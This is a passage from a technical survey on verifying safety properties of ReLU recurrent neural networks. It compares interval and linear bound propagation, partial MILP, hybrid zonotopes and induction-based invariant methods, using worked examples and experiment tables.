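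The resulting set always contains the true reachable set, so the method stays sound. Raising N_b can only shrink the resulting set, which becomes exact once N_b reaches the number of unstable ReLUs. With a fixed N_b, each final check has at most 2^(N_b) cases however large T is, provided that the sets of starting states and forbidden states add no binary factors. But as T grows, a fixed N_b leaves more ReLUs relaxed.

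For the two carts, Zhang and Xu compare the exact sets, which have nine binary factors at step 5, to the sets computed with a limit of two. They also compare five limits at step 5 for a network with ten hidden units. The plots show that the sets grow as the limit falls, but Zhang and Xu report neither the areas of the sets nor the running times, so the experiments do not establish how much each binary factor improves accuracy or adds to the running time.

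Triangle area can also be a poor guide to which ReLUs matter. In the toy network at T = 10, using the bounds from the LP relaxation, the triangle for y1 has area 1/2 at every step, while the triangle for z has area t/2 at step t. A limit of nine binary factors would therefore assign them all to z at steps 2 to 10. But the error comes from y1, so the upper bound on z would stay at 5, the same as with no binary factors. Zhang and Xu note that their method can use other rankings, including those branch-and-bound solvers use to choose where to split.

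## What do approximate methods gain, and what do they give up?

An approximate method would be most useful if it could estimate a network's worst output with a guaranteed error. Bournez and colleagues state that even this is hard for their width-4 networks. The worst output is the smallest one over all permitted starting points and all steps up to T. Estimating it with an error below 1/4 is NP-hard when T is written in unary and NEXP-hard when T is written in binary, and no algorithm can do it when T has no limit.

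The unary result also follows from the width-4 network in *Fractal Gadgets*. Its output reaches 0 if the 3-SAT formula is satisfiable and stays at 1/2 or above if it isn't. Estimating the minimum output with an error below 1/4 would therefore solve 3-SAT, because the estimate would be below 1/4 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For the binary case, Bournez and colleagues rely on the flag x4. Some invalid starting points, such as an x1 just below 1/4, raise this flag only slightly, and the paper's main text doesn't explain how to turn that small increase into a fixed gap.

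Wide networks give an even stronger result. In Sälzer and Lange's one-layer construction, the output y reaches v/2 if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds v/2 − 1 if it is not. Adding one more ReLU, ReLU(y − v/2 + 1), gives a network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose largest output is exactly 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise. Always guessing 1/2 for the largest output gives an error of 1/2, and unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller error for all such networks.

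Efficient methods therefore give one-sided results. A sound approximate method computes a bound on the network's output and returns "safe" or "unknown", while testing can only prove that a network is unsafe.

### Bound propagation through time

The least computationally demanding sound method for recurrent networks stores only a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate of the state. Hosseini and colleagues call it bound propagation through time. It starts with the limits of the starting set, computes the next state's limits from those of the current state and input, and repeats this step T times. It then compares the final limits with the forbidden region.

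Interval arithmetic computes the upper limit of a weighted sum by using the upper limits of quantities with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. It does the reverse for the lower limit, then applies the ReLU to both. Each step takes about twice as much computation as running the network for one step, so the total computation is proportional to the number of steps, T.

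In the toy network, the upper limit on z rises by 1 at every step, so z_T ≤ T. This proves that z_2 ≤ 2 but leaves z_3 ≤ 2 undecided.

The final test in the published algorithm is wrong because it checks the property at only two points, one with every coordinate at its lower limit and one with every coordinate at its upper limit. Suppose the property is a − b ≤ 0 and both a and b lie in [0, 1]. The difference is 0 at both points, so the test passes, but a = 1 and b = 0 violates the property. A correct test would use the upper limit of a and the lower limit of b. The mistake doesn't affect properties that limit a single coordinate, such as the spacecraft's tilt.

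### How the error grows through the hidden state

Separate limits also lose the relationships between hidden units, and the recurrent weights can magnify this loss at every step. A hand calculation with two units shows how:

h1 becomes ReLU(0.6·h1 − 0.8·h2 + 12)

h2 becomes ReLU(0.8·h1 + 0.6·h2 − 4)

The state (10, 10) stays where it is, and nearby states rotate around it. If both units start within 0.1 of 10, they always stay within 0.15 of it. Interval arithmetic multiplies its bound on this distance by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 at every step. After ten steps, its bounds are 10 ± 2.9. At step 14, the bounds on each ReLU's input are 10 ± 11.1, so both units look unstable, although they are always active.

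Interval widths stay bounded for any T if the absolute weights in each row of W_h add up to less than 1. If they add up to more than 1, the widths can grow exponentially even when the true reachable set does not grow.

Linear bound propagation reduces this error by bounding each unit with linear functions of the inputs and starting state instead of fixed numbers. In the rotating network, these functions are exact because both units stay active, and the bounds stay within 10 ± 0.15. For an unstable ReLU, the upper function is the top side of the triangle relaxation. DeepPoly, a widely used method of this kind, chooses one of the two lower sides, 0 or s, for each unit. An LP relaxation uses both lower sides, so it is tighter but slower.

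In the toy network, linear bounds account for the inputs that y1 and y2 share. They give z_T ≤ T/2, the same bound as the LP relaxation.

The improvement over many steps depends on tracing the functions back to the start of the run. Step t requires substitutions through t earlier steps, so the total number of substitutions over T steps grows as T². The algorithm of Hosseini and colleagues allows linear bounds within a step but passes only numerical limits on to the next, so in the rotating network it would still multiply the width by 1.4 at each step.

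POPQORN, a 2019 method by Ching-Yun Ko and others, uses linear bounds to measure how much input change a recurrent network can tolerate. According to Jacoby and colleagues, how well it scales depends heavily on the number of steps.

### Fixing phases before an exact search

Approximate bounds can also speed up an exact method. In adaptive splitting, as Hosseini and colleagues describe it, bound propagation runs before the solver, removes the binary variable of every ReLU it proves stable, and passes the computed bounds to the solver. The result is still exact, because the method fixes a ReLU's phase only when it has proved that no run can use the other one.

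This was the fastest method in the spacecraft experiment, but its benefit depends on the bounds. For the rotating network, interval arithmetic would leave both units unstable from step 14 onwards, which would give the solver two unnecessary binary variables at each of those steps.

### Keeping only the most useful binary variables

More computing time often helps little once an exact search has become too large. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, measured this with α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier that had won the four previous annual competitions. They used it to try to prove that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer. The table gives percentages of all test images. The last column gives the share for which the verifier found no proof within 2,000 seconds and attacks found no counterexample.

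| Classifier | ReLUs | Proved, 10 s limit | Proved, 2,000 s limit | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 33 | 40 | 50 |
| Digits, 5 layers of 200 | 1,000 | 46 | 50 | 46 |
| Digits, 8 layers of 100 | 800 | 23 | 28 | 58 |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200 | 1,600 | 35 | 37 | 54 |
| Digits, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 41 | 44 | 50 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 16,634 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
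| Photographs, trained for verification | 107,496 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

For the smallest network, the average time per image rose from 6.9 to 1,026 seconds for a gain of seven percentage points. A full MILP with a 10,000-second limit also proved only 40%. The largest network was easy to verify because its developers had trained it to be, but it classified only 29% of the images correctly.

Liao and colleagues instead solve many small MILPs, going through the network layer by layer to compute bounds for each neuron. Each MILP keeps binary variables for a few selected ReLUs and uses the triangle relaxation for the others, so its worst-case solving time is exponential only in the number of those variables. The bounds are valid because the relaxed problem still contains every real run of the network, and each improved bound tightens the triangles in later MILPs.

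The accuracy of partial MILP depends on which ReLUs keep their binary variables. An earlier version ranked the neurons of the previous layer by the size of their outgoing weights. Liao and colleagues also tried scores that branch-and-bound solvers use to choose where to split. These scores were more accurate, but they estimate a ReLU's importance without accounting for which phase matters for the bound being computed, and the relevant phase can change the estimate greatly.

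Solution-aware scoring first solves one LP relaxation and uses its solution to determine each ReLU's relevant phase. A ReLU's score provably never underestimates how much the bound would improve if that ReLU became exact, so leaving a low-scoring ReLU relaxed loosens the bound only slightly. The method reached the same accuracy with about one sixth as many binary variables as the earlier ranking.

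In the toy network, the relaxed solution shows that the error comes from y1. At T = 10, the relaxation reaches its largest z when all inputs are 0. At that point every y1 is 1/2, although ReLU(0) = 0, while every z equals the ReLU of its own input. The triangle areas that Zhang and Xu used for hybrid zonotopes had instead suggested that the error came from z.

The complete verifier of Liao and colleagues first runs α,β-CROWN with a short time limit, then uses partial MILP on the images still undecided. On the first six networks in the table, it reduced the undecided share from 20–58% to 8–15%. It took 46 to about 420 seconds per image on average, depending on the network.

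These experiments cover only feed-forward networks. For a recurrent layer with n units run for T steps, the same approach would need up to nT small calculations, each containing the relaxed constraints of all earlier steps. If the number of binary variables per calculation stays fixed, the total work is polynomial in T. However, as with hybrid zonotopes, a longer run leaves more ReLUs relaxed.

### One induction step instead of T copies

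Bound propagation and partial MILP work through every step of the run. Jacoby and colleagues use a proof by induction instead. They guess a bound on the hidden state as a function of time, then verify that if the bound holds before a step, it also holds afterward.

Their example is a network with one recurrent unit,

v_t = ReLU(v_(t−1) + x_t), with v_0 = 0,

where each input lies between −3 and 3. The property is that v stays below 16 for five steps. The method builds a feed-forward network containing a single copy of the unit, with the inputs x, t and m, where m stands for the previous state v_(t−1). The proposed invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1).

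1. At t = 1, m is 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If m ≤ 3(t − 1), then v is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so the invariant also holds at the next step.
3. For t up to 5, v is therefore at most 15, and the property holds.

A feed-forward verifier can check the second and third statements exactly. Each query contains one ReLU, while the unrolled network contains five. Each query would still contain one ReLU for 1,000 steps and a limit of 3,001.

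The method also solves the toy network for any T, because an exact query about a single step is enough to verify the invariant z ≤ 0.

For a single recurrent unit, Jacoby and colleagues use binary search to look for a slope a such that m ≤ a(t − 1), and for a similar lower limit. If the induction step fails, the proposed limit is too tight, so they increase a. If the induction step succeeds but the property does not follow, the limit is too loose, so they decrease a.

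### When no suitable invariant turns up

The search can fail because the true limit on the state is not a straight line in t. For example, take

h_t = ReLU(h_(t−1)/2 + x_t), with h_0 = 0 and x_t in [0, 1].

The state always stays below 2. But h_1 can be 1, so the slope of a linear bound must be at least 1, and the best such bound is h_t ≤ t. At T = 20 this gives 20, which is too loose to prove that h stays below 3. Interval arithmetic instead gives the exact bounds 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on.

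If the weight is 2 instead of 1/2, no linear invariant exists beyond the first step. The state can reach 2^t − 1, which soon exceeds any linear function of t, and the induction step already fails at t = 2, where it would require 2a + 1 ≤ 2a. Interval arithmetic is again exact.

The published search algorithm returns "False" when its best linear invariant is too weak. Jacoby and colleagues make clear that this result means "unknown". The network may be unsafe, or proving it safe may require a different kind of invariant.

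Several recurrent units in one layer make the search harder, because the limit on one unit depends on the limits on the others. In another example from Jacoby and colleagues, the first unit computes ReLU(m1 + m2 − x), with x between −3 and 3. A slope of 8 works for this unit if m2 is always 0, but if the slope for m2 has to rise to 2, the induction step needs 3 + 10(t − 1) ≤ 8t. They present this as a failure within three steps, but the inequality holds through t = 3 and fails at t = 4, where it would require 33 ≤ 32.

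The RnnVerify tool uses a MILP to choose all the slopes of a layer together. This MILP contains constraints for every step up to T, so the search for an invariant depends on T even though the final queries do not. In the reported experiments this was never the bottleneck, and 85% of the running time went into checking induction steps.

### What the invariant experiments measured

Jacoby and colleagues first compared RnnVerify with the 2019 unrolling on a small speaker-recognition network. At T = 180, RnnVerify answered a query in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. However, the unrolling is a weak baseline here too.

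They then ran 2,850 queries on six larger networks. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them, or 67%, with a median time of 5.4 seconds and a maximum of 5,701 seconds. It left the other 931 undecided. The table gives the number of proofs out of 25 for selected values of T.

| Recurrent units | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | Average seconds at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 8.6 |
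| 2, then 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 264.4 |
| 4, then 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 24.3 |
| 4, then 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 71.3 |

The number of proofs falls as T grows, most sharply for the network with eight units in one layer. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the linear limits keep widening while the actual values usually do not grow much. In a few cases the number of proofs rose with T, which they traced to numerical instability in the solvers. Tran and colleagues' counterexamples, described in the previous section, conflict with these results and are another reason to treat the counts with caution.

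### Invariants without a fixed formula

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants without assuming a straight line or any other formula. They run two searches together:

- One starts from the permitted starting states and computes the reachable set one step at a time. If a new set lies entirely inside the union of the earlier ones, that union is an invariant.
- The other starts from the whole state space and applies the network's step to it repeatedly. If every state in the result is safe after k steps, the network is safe from step k onwards.

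At every step they also check the reachable set itself for violations, which covers the early part of the run.

The network with the weight 1/2 shows why both searches are useful. Starting from 0, its reachable sets are [0, 1], [0, 1.5], [0, 1.75] and so on. Each set is larger than the last, so the search from the starting state never ends. The other search starts from the whole state space. If that space is [0, 100], each step halves the amount by which the upper limit exceeds 2. After seven steps the upper limit is about 2.8, which proves that the state stays below 3 from then on.

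Both searches succeeded in the pole-balancing experiment. For the strictest angle limit, π/40, the search from the starting states found an invariant after three steps for the controller with one layer of 32 units. The search from the whole state space found one for the controller with two layers of 16 units.

The number of steps these searches need does not depend on T, but each additional step makes the sets more complicated and the MILPs larger. Bound propagation can replace the MILPs to save time, but an apparent violation then does not prove a real one, because the network may be unable to reach the bad state.

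### Comparing the guarantees

The table compares the methods on networks with exact arithmetic. "Safe" answers are reliable in every row, provided the implementation is correct.

| Method | Possible definite answers | How the work depends on T | Why it may answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Safe | Proportional to T | Lost relationships between quantities |
| Linear bounds traced to the start | Safe | Grows with T² | Triangle relaxation too loose |
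| Adaptive splitting and a full MILP | Safe, unsafe | Exponential in the worst case | Time limit reached |
| Partial MILP with a fixed number of binary variables | Safe | Polynomial | Too many ReLUs relaxed |
| Linear invariants | Safe | Final queries do not grow, but the search may | No suitable straight-line limit |
| Invariant search with MILPs | Safe for all time, unsafe | Depends on the search depth instead | Depth or time limit reached |

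An "unknown" answer doesn't indicate how likely the network is to be unsafe. Interval bounds give this answer for the toy network at T = 3, although z is always 0. They would give the same answer for a unit that adds an input from [0, 1] at each step and so can reach 3. Somebody who needs a proof of safety before using a network has to treat both cases as failures.

The reason for the answer affects what to try next. More time cannot improve interval bounds, since the calculation has already finished, but linear bounds or a partial MILP may succeed. If a linear invariant is too weak, a search without a fixed formula may find a better one. Measurements by Liao and colleagues suggest that extending the time limit may add little when an exact search has run out of time.

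Searching for counterexamples can also settle some undecided cases. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, the smallest digit classifier labelled 99% of the original images correctly. Attacks found a harmful change for 9% of all images, which reduced the undecided share from 59% to 50%.
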